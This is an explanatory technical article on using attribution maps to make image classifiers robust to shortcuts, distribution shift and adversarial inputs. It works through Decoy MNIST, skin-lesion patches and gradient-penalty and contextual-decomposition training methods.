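# Using input attribution to make models robust to distribution shift, spurious correlations and adversarial inputs

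## Attribution maps, shortcuts and three kinds of robustness

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or relevance map, scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The parts are words in a text and pixels or small regions in an image, where the scores usually appear as a heatmap. Researchers developed most of the methods over the past decade or so to explain the predictions of neural networks, and soon hoped to use the maps to correct models too. For example, if a map shows that a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, it might help somebody fix the classifier before it is used on a picture of a cow on a beach. This depends on the map being right about the model, which is hard to establish.

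### How to compute a map

Suppose a model takes an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and returns a score $f(x)$ for one class, such as "cow". The simplest attribution is the input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in feature $i$. One backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value to give $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.

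These two can rank the features differently even in a linear model. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input be $(1, 5)$, so the score is 8.

| | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 5 | 1 | 5 |

$x_1$ matters more by the gradient, and $x_2$ matters more by the product. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.1 can move the score by 0.3 through $x_1$ but only by 0.1 through $x_2$. The product measures contribution compared with zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score by 5, and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by 3. Anyone using an attribution map to make a model robust has to know which of these quantities is relevant to the failure they want to fix.

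Zero is itself a choice. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, makes that choice explicit by comparing the input with a baseline $b$ that stands for the absence of the features. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the derivative with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. In the linear example, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives $(3, 5)$ again, while a baseline of $(0, 4)$ gives $(3, 1)$ and reverses the ranking of the two features. With a black baseline, a black pixel in a photograph always scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily.

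Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path to deal with saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the problem with the one-feature model $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.993, all of it due to the single feature. But the gradient at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034, because the curve has flattened out by then. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993.

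Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of feature maps, grids $A^k$ that each record where some visual pattern occurs. For each grid in the last convolutional layer, the method averages the gradients of the class score with respect to the grid's cells to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative values with zero, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. Since the grids are much smaller than the image, the result marks regions rather than individual pixels.

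Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the input. A neuron $i$ receives a share of the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron $j$ above it, in proportion to its contribution $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to that neuron, where $w_{ij}$ is the connecting weight:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

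The total stays equal to $f(x)$ at every layer, so the pixel scores again sum to the output. On the linear example, LRP gives $(3, 5)$, the same as gradient times input.

Perturbation methods treat the model as a black box and need only its inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers each patch of the image in turn with a neutral value and records how far the score falls. LIME switches off many random combinations of image parts and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Both methods must run the model many times. A more serious problem is that a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is odd rather than because the covered patch was important.

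Because attribution has so many definitions, different maps of the same prediction often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that we can learn about the model from such a conflict only if the methods share the same baseline, path and way of removing features. That seems right, and it means that a prediction has no single attribution map independent of those choices.

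### Shortcuts, shifts and attacks

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A core feature belongs to the thing itself and stays predictive when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned location instead of shape. An ordinary test set cannot expose this problem because it is a random sample of the same data, so the shortcut works there too.

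Researchers measure the damage by dividing the test data into groups by label and shortcut, then reporting worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. In the dataset, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender served as the shortcut, it reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the network had fitted the exceptions without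 learning anything general from them.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't use attribution. They trained on the loss of whichever group was doing worst and stopped training early, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0% and lowered average accuracy to 93.2%. This method needs a group label for every training image, so somebody must know the shortcut in advance. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires group labels and knowledge of the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that choosing between models becomes unreliable when the validation data contain very few examples from the minority groups, as they often do in medicine.

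Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A shortcut that stops working is one case, but blur, fog, a new camera or an unusual viewpoint can also lower accuracy, even when no single feature is responsible. Researchers measure robustness to these shifts by accuracy on a test set deliberately made or chosen to differ from the training data. Much of this work starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images, ImageNet-A gathers natural photographs that several strong models got wrong, and ObjectNet varies background, rotation and viewpoint in a controlled way. Results on corruptions are usually averaged over types and severities.

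Large pretrained models still have this problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), simulated glass blur lowered ImageNet accuracy by 9.4% for a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Frost lowered accuracy by 3.3% for a food classifier built on DINOv2, another general-purpose image model.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. The most common limit caps the change to any one pixel, so a perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark, uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and $4/255$ for ImageNet. These limits allow shifts of at most eight and four brightness levels out of 256, respectively. Robust accuracy is the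 share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the limit.

Nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a stronger attack might have succeeded where theirs failed. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. AutoAttack is still the common standard, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses its results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. Even robust models lose considerable accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a Swin-B, an image transformer, correctly classified 79.1% of a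 sample of 1,000 ImageNet images when they were clean and 53.1% under AutoAttack.

The three problems overlap. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as testing a model on the shifted data that is worst for that particular model, and suggest that some attacks succeed by altering shortcuts too faint for people to see. But fixing one problem may not help with another. Replacing grass with sand changes most pixels by far more than 4/255, so a model could resist every perturbation within that limit and still fail to recognize the cow on the beach. A classifier that has learned to ignore the background may still fail in fog.

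### What people do with the maps

The oldest use of attribution maps is inspection. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to every photograph in a set of faces, made it bolder on most of the smiling ones, and trained a classifier to recognise smiles. LRP heatmaps showed high relevance on the watermark and, for some pictures, very little on the mouth. A person checking maps one at a time can miss a shortcut, because a picture without it may yield a sensible map. Software can group thousands of maps by similarity, so that a person has only a few typical patterns to judge.

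Inspection can lead to correction. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe a loop in which the model makes a prediction and produces an explanation, a person marks what is wrong with the explanation, and the next round of training takes the marks into account. The marks usually take the form of a mask, an annotation that separates relevant from irrelevant parts of the input. Explanation-guided training then minimises

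$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}$$

where $L_{\text{map}}$ grows as the attribution map departs from the mask and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. In the simplest version $L_{\text{map}}$ is a penalty on input gradients in the irrelevant region. Other versions reward attribution in the relevant region. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a reward does not ensure that the model stops using the shortcut, and that people usually find it easier to mark what is wrong than what is right.

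Saturation can make a gradient penalty small even when the model relies on the penalized feature. In the model $1 - e^{-5x}$, the squared gradient at $x = 1$ is about 0.001, although the score depends only on $x$. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by making the model stop using a feature or by flattening the score around the training examples while the model still uses it. A cleaner map after training is by itself weak evidence that the model has stopped using a shortcut, and accuracy on data where the shortcut misleads is much better evidence.

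Maps can also be used to screen inputs at run time without changing the model. A separate program computes the map of each input and flags those whose maps look unlike the maps of ordinary inputs. The idea is that the model may label adversarial or unfamiliar inputs in an unusual way. However, an attacker who knows about the screen can try to fool both it and the classifier. Sarpong and Commey report that small manipulations can produce almost any map while hardly changing the prediction.

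### Whether the map reflects the model

All of this assumes that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses rather than what a person would find reasonable. There is no agreed test for faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are *sufficiency*, which checks whether the highlighted parts alone preserve the prediction, and *comprehensiveness*, which checks whether deleting those parts destroys it.

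A film-review classifier might answer "positive" whenever it finds either "superb" or "moving". If a review contains both, an explanation that highlights only "superb" gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because that word alone preserves the answer, but scores zero on comprehensiveness, because "moving" is still there after "superb" is deleted. The same problem arises with a model that can recognise a cow by either the animal or the grass. Covering the grass doesn't change the answer, even though the grass alone would be enough for the model to answer "cow".

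*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of interventions on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in training. By this strict standard, gradient methods fail the first condition because a derivative describes only tiny changes, and perturbation methods fail the second because their baseline inputs lie outside the training distribution. Switching from one family of methods to the other therefore does not make the attributions faithful.

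A more modest approach is to rule out maps that cannot be faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they randomly shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the model learned. They ran the tests on an ImageNet classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

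Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant that keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network. The maps from both failed methods stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

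With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so the product is zero there for any network, and the heatmap takes the shape of the digit. Someone judging by eye could easily accept such a map from a network that had learned nothing.

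Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had influenced the results of the sanity checks. When a digit is the only object in an image, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both show the digit, and this similarity is not evidence against the method. They designed tasks where the right map was known and differed from what an untrained network would give. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting that object. They concluded that the test is weak because, although it can detect a map that ignores the model, passing it does not show that the map has found the features the model uses.

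Their experiments also suggest a better test, in which researchers plant a shortcut in the data and confirm that the trained model depends on it. They then know what a faithful map should highlight, and they can remove the shortcut afterwards to see whether a correction worked.

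## Handwritten digits with a planted clue

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) planted a shortcut of this kind in images of handwritten digits and trained a network to ignore it. Much of the later work on explanation-guided training builds on the paper's loss function, which penalises input gradients wherever a mask marks the input as irrelevant.

### The loss, term by term

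Take $N$ training examples with $D$ features each and $K$ possible classes. For example $n$, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask is a table $A$ of zeros and ones, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$. Training looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

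The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct classes. The last term is weight decay, a standard way to keep the network's weights small. The middle term, weighted by $\lambda$, is new. It measures how fast the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes with each feature that the mask marks, then adds up the squares of these gradients.

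An example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so people can annotate only some of the examples. A mask of all ones penalises every gradient, which researchers had already tried in 1992 as a way to improve generalisation.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and in many good models they should be small. If a network already assigns a probability near 1 to the digit 7, slightly darkening a stroke should hardly change its output. They penalized gradients on irrelevant features instead, where the target is zero. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked features, since people's masks may be imprecise.

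Input gradients are also fast to compute, which matters because the loss needs a new map of every annotated example on each pass through the data. On digit images, Ross and colleagues measured about 1.54 seconds for a LIME explanation and 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient. Explaining all 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, would take about 26 hours per pass with LIME and under three seconds with gradients.

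### The penalty in a two-feature model

A logistic model with two features makes the penalty easy to compute. Let $p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ be the probability of the first class, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x_1$ is the core feature and $x_2$ is the clue. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-p)w_2$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p\,w_2$. They add up to $(1-2p)w_2$, so the penalty on the clue is

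$$\lambda\,(1-2p)^2\,w_2^2$$

With $w_2 = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, it takes these values:

| $p$ | Penalty | Slope of $p$ in $x_2$ | $p$ after raising $x_2$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 7.29 | 0.14 | 0.997 |

The penalty is zero exactly where the clue influences the prediction most. The clue's weight is 3 in every row, so a zero penalty at one example is no evidence that the model ignores the clue.

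In this model the blind spot does little harm. The same weight $w_2$ applies to every example, so penalising it on the confident ones also lowers it for the uncertain ones. Summing over the classes also helps, because a penalty on only the predicted class would be $(0.05 \times 3)^2 = 0.0225$ at $p = 0.95$ and would shrink as training made the model more confident.

A deep network is less constrained, because it can be flat around every training image and steep in between. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate was supposed to matter. After training with the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran almost vertically past each training point, as it should, but curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved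 that for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth regression models, a function with zero slope at every training point still varies with the irrelevant feature unless the whole function is very smooth. However, smoothing the whole function also weakens its response to the core features.

### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

An MNIST image is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a digit from 0 to 9. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues put a 4-by-4 grey swatch in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch's brightness was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 had a white swatch and a 9 had a very dark one. In the test images, the brightness was random.

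The network was small, with two hidden layers. On ordinary MNIST, it reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. With the swatches, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. Both input gradients and LIME highlighted the swatch in an image of a 7 that the network had misclassified as a 3. When masks covered the swatch in every training image, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without swatches.

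Iris-Cancer applies the same idea to tables of numbers. Ross and colleagues combined two datasets so that each of the 100 rows held four measurements of an iris flower and 30 breast cancer features, and either part could predict the label. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. With masks on those four features, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the measurements were present. The drop in accuracy without masks shows that the network depended on the flower measurements, but LIME missed this and identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer data.

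Networks differ in how much the swatches mislead them. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, repeated Decoy MNIST with a different network and got 63.9% accuracy without masks. The 2017 penalty raised this to 92.2% and raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%. A version that also keeps gradients small at points near each image raised both further.

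### How many masks it takes

Ross and colleagues studied how the number of masks affected what a network learned on a toy problem with 5×5-pixel images in four colours. Two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. Masks on the corners could make it learn the top-row rule instead, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data. With fewer masks or a smaller $\lambda$, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules.

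Fifty annotated examples were enough if every training step included some of them. They made up only about 0.2% of the data, so a random batch of 256 examples would have contained one about half the time, and many steps would have had no penalty.

A few masks are enough for digits too. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) used a variant with a swatch in all four corners, which lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Masks on 189 training images brought it back to within 1.7 points of the original. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks were enough for the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST. So few are enough probably largely because the swatch looks much the same in every image, so what the network learns from a few masks carries over to the rest.

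### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Developers normally choose a setting such as $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, a held-out part of the training data. That fails here because the validation images contain the same clue. On Decoy MNIST, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training with the swatches and 98% without them, so the best validation accuracy would probably come from using no penalty.

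Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. The penalty is then large enough to steer training away from solutions that use the clue, but small enough that the network still learns the labels. If $\lambda$ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing. In most of their experiments the rule led to $\lambda = 1000$, and changing this by a factor of ten made little difference. They could check that the rule worked by measuring accuracy on test data where the clue was random, but someone with a real shortcut and no such data could not.

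Later comparisons often avoid the problem. Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, and Heo and colleagues tuned their methods on validation images in which the clue pointed to the wrong digit. Their scores therefore measure how well each method performs when data without the shortcut is available for tuning.

### Finding another explanation without masks

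For cases where nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues proposed find-another-explanation, a method that trains a series of models and makes each one avoid the features that earlier ones relied on. The first model trains without a mask. The program then computes that model's input gradients on every training example and marks each feature whose gradient is at least some fraction, often 0.67, of the largest one for that example. These marks become the mask for the second model. The third model's mask combines the marks from the first two, and so on. The series ends when accuracy drops or the maps stop changing.

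On the toy images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, which could use neither, did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without swatches, although its training did not specify where the swatches were. On Iris-Cancer, the later models relied less on the flowers and had higher test accuracy.

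A person still has to choose among the models. On Iris-Cancer the later models had lower training accuracy than the first, so choosing by training accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Choosing the last model would not work either, because on Decoy MNIST some of the last models had gone back to using the swatches. The method relies on an expert to recognise from the maps when a model is using a bad reason, which is easy when the clue is a grey square in a corner but much harder when every map looks plausible.

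The series can also fail at the first step. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives the example of points in a plane, with one class at the top right and the other at the bottom left. Either coordinate alone is enough to separate the classes perfectly, with a vertical or a horizontal boundary. But the first network usually learns a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates. The mask then covers both, and later models get a uniform penalty that doesn't push them towards different features.

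Ross's remedy is to train the models at the same time and penalise each pair for having similar gradients. If $v$ and $w$ are the gradients of two models at the same input, the penalty is their squared cosine similarity,

$$\frac{(v \cdot w)^2}{(v \cdot v)(w \cdot w) + 10^{-6}}$$

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. In the example, two networks trained this way found the vertical and the horizontal boundary.

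### Later methods on the same kind of test

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues proposed a typology of methods that correct a model through its explanations. It sorts the methods by how they select examples, explain predictions, obtain feedback and revise the model. The researchers compared six methods on Decoy MNIST and on a version with the same swatches on pictures of clothing. All six selected examples at random and took masks as feedback, so they differed only in how they explained predictions and revised the model.

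| Method | Explanation | Revision | Digits, test accuracy (%) | Clothing, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | none | 78.9 | 58.3 |
| Right for the right reasons | input gradient | penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| The same with Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| Right for better reasons | influence functions | penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 |
| CDEP | contextual decomposition | penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 |
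| HINT | Grad-CAM | reward | 96.6 | 58.2 |
| Counterexamples | LIME | extra images | 98.9 | 87.7 |
| Trained without swatches | none | none | 98.8 | 89.1 |

Influence functions estimate how changes to a training example would alter the trained model. Contextual decomposition splits each layer's output into a part that comes from the marked region and a part from the rest of the image.

On the digits, every method came within about two points of the accuracy of the network trained without swatches. The methods differed more on the clothing pictures, where the original gradient penalty recovered all the lost accuracy and HINT, which rewards attention to the object, recovered none. This fits Friedrich and colleagues' warning that a network trained with such a reward may still use the shortcut. But HINT gained 21 points on the same pictures when its masks covered only half of the relevant region,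 so its failure with full masks may be partly due to tuning.

They also measured how much of the swatch each kind of map still highlighted after the correction. For the gradient penalty on digits, the figure fell from 23.1% to zero with input gradients, from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME. Training against one kind of map therefore removes the swatch most fully from that kind. The corrected network was as accurate as one trained without swatches, so LIME probably overstated how much the network still used them. The measure may add to the overstatement, since it counts any pixel above a cut-off, however weak the attribution.

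Another check used meaningless masks, which marked a small patch of background away from both the digit and the swatch. A sound method should gain nothing from these. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 points on digits, well within the variation between runs. CDEP gained 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks, so its improvement on this test had little to do with where the person marked the clue.

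Heo and colleagues also found that all methods did about equally well on the original Decoy MNIST, and built a harder version. In this version, the clue fills half of the image, and the two halves swap places at random. Plain training reached 15.1% accuracy, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The gradient penalty reached 72.5% on average and 46.2% for the worst digit. It was also sensitive to $\lambda$ here. In a separate series of runs, accuracy was 64.1% at $\lambda = 10$ but between 39% and 51% at five other values from 5 to 1,000.

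Training the network on worst-case changes to the irrelevant half reached 67.6%, and combining this with the penalty reached 96.9%. Gradients on the training images may explain why the combination works well. The penalty had made the network much less sensitive to the clue, but apparently also to the digit. Training on bounds for such changes, a related method, kept the network responsive to the digit but left it more sensitive to the clue than the penalty did.

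### What a clue in a known place cannot show

The counterexample method in the table raises doubt about whether these tests need attribution at all. It uses the mask to overwrite the swatch with random values and adds the altered copies to the training data. A person may use a LIME map to find the clue, but the training loss doesn't use one. The method matched the gradient penalty on digits and came within two points of it on clothing, so ordinary training on edited images does nearly as well if someone knows where the clue is and can replace it with something harmless.

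The gradient penalty works better when masks are scarce or incomplete. Counterexamples needed considerably more annotated images. When the masks covered only half of each swatch, counterexamples gained 6.7 points on digits, while the penalty gained 19.6. The penalty also doesn't require anyone to decide what should replace the clue, a choice that is simple for a grey square but not for the background of a photograph.

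Planted clues can also be unrealistic. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), which deals with text, argues that a planted clue should be able to occur naturally if the findings are to carry over to real data. It adds that researchers must check that the model has learned the clue. Decoy MNIST meets the second condition, given the fall to 55%, but hardly meets the first, because handwritten digits don't naturally come with a square that encodes the answer.

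Real data may also contain several shortcuts, and Ghitu and colleagues warn that a model made to ignore one may rely more heavily on the others. Decoy MNIST cannot reveal this problem because, once the model ignores the swatch, the digit is the main thing left to learn from.

Finally, the swatch never overlaps the digit, so a mask can separate the two perfectly. Suppose the shortcut were instead stroke thickness, because whoever wrote the 7s in the training data used a thicker pen. Any mask that covered the thickness would also cover the digit's shape, since both lie in the same pixels.

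## Skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches

A large public collection of skin-lesion photographs, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), contains a clue similar to the one researchers planted in Decoy MNIST, but this one was not planted. About half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, next to the lesion, while none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A network can therefore classify many benign images correctly by detecting patches, without learning anything about skin.

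### The patches and their masks

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 of these photographs, of which 19,372 were benign and 2,282 malignant. The most worrying error is that the network might call a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it. That error can't be measured directly because the collection has no photographs of malignant lesions with patches. But the shortcut also causes many mistakes on benign lesions without a patch, because if a patch counts as evidence for "benign", its absence counts as evidence for "malignant".

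A standard program divided each image into regions of similar colour, and a rule then picked out the regions whose average colour was far from that of light skin, so nobody had to draw the masks by hand. The rule would need changing for a collection with a wider range of skin tones.

Rieger and colleagues noticed another shortcut, which they did not mask. By their rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones show a ruler or other measure, because doctors often want to record the size of a lesion they believe to be cancerous. The network learned to use the ruler whether or not they penalised its use of the patches.

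### Penalising the patch's share of the score

Their method is CDEP, one of the six that Friedrich and colleagues later compared on digits and clothing. It uses contextual decomposition to split the network's class scores $g(x)$:

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels $S$ and $\gamma$ is everything else. Training then minimises

$$L = \sum_{i,c} -y_{ic}\log f(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda\sum_i \big\|\beta(x_{i,S}) - t_i\big\|_1$$

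where $f(x_i)_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $t_i$ is the contribution that a person wants the group to have. For the patches, $t_i$ is zero.

A gradient penalty needs the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory in a large network. Contextual decomposition needs only a forward pass, and it works well with a pretrained network whose early layers stay fixed. Rieger and colleagues used VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained only its last layers. The saving depends on keeping the early layers fixed. When they trained a whole small network on Decoy MNIST, CDEP, their penalty based on contextual decomposition, used more memory than the gradient penalty and took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11.2.

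The paper reports AUC and F1 instead of accuracy, because a classifier that always answered "benign" would be right on 89% of the skin images. AUC is the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher cancer score than a random benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer warnings that are correct.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
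|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, by margins that were small but larger than the variation across three runs. Dropping every training image that had a patch achieved about half the improvement without using attribution.

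The gradient penalty made the network much worse. Rieger and colleagues concluded that it impedes the learning of relevant features, but the comparison was uneven. Memory limits forced them to use batches of 16 images and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for good settings. Heo and colleagues later tried both methods on a small network without pretraining and found little difference. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% with the gradient penalty and 60.9% with CDEP.

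Contextual decomposition can also help with shortcuts that, like stroke thickness, lie in the same pixels as the core feature, so that no mask can isolate them. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class its own colour and inverted the colours in the test set, which lowered a plain network's accuracy to 0.2%. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels but not those of larger groups. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, which is still poor for a digit classifier, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%.

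### Why one gradient can mislead

Let $x$ be the visibility of a patch, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a network gives the probability of "benign" as the logistic function $f(x) = \sigma(10x)$. In a training image with a clear patch, $x = 1$ and the gradient is

$$f'(1) = 10\,\sigma(10)\,\big(1-\sigma(10)\big) \approx 0.0005$$

A penalty on this gradient would be close to zero, even though the patch alone raises the output from 0.5 at $x = 0$ to almost 1.

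The original gradient penalty avoids this problem because it differentiates the summed log probabilities of the classes. In this example their derivative is about −10, which gives a large penalty. But suppose the score inside $\sigma$ rises as $10x$ up to $x = 0.9$ and then stays at 9. The derivative at $x = 1$ is then zero whichever form of the output we differentiate, but removing the patch still lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.5. Heo and colleagues' network for points in a plane had learned flat regions like this around its training points.

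Ghitu and colleagues describe the problem as fragility. The gradient of a network is fragile around $x$ if it changes a lot within a small distance $\varepsilon$. Formally, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

If $\delta$ is zero, the network is linear in that neighbourhood and one gradient describes it completely, but if $\delta$ is large, the gradient at the training image is a poor predictor of the network's behaviour nearby. In the logistic example with $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ is about 2.5, or 5,000 times the gradient that a penalty at $x = 1$ would measure.

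### Training the output to stay fixed

Heo and colleagues stopped penalising the explanation and trained the network to give the right answer however the masked features change. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, they minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, $\kappa$ limits the change to each pixel and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The method borrows from adversarial training, but the attack may touch only the masked pixels. In the logistic example, the loss at $x = 1$ is about 0.00005. If $\kappa = 1$, the attack can remove the patch and raise the loss to 0.69, so training has a strong reason to change the network.

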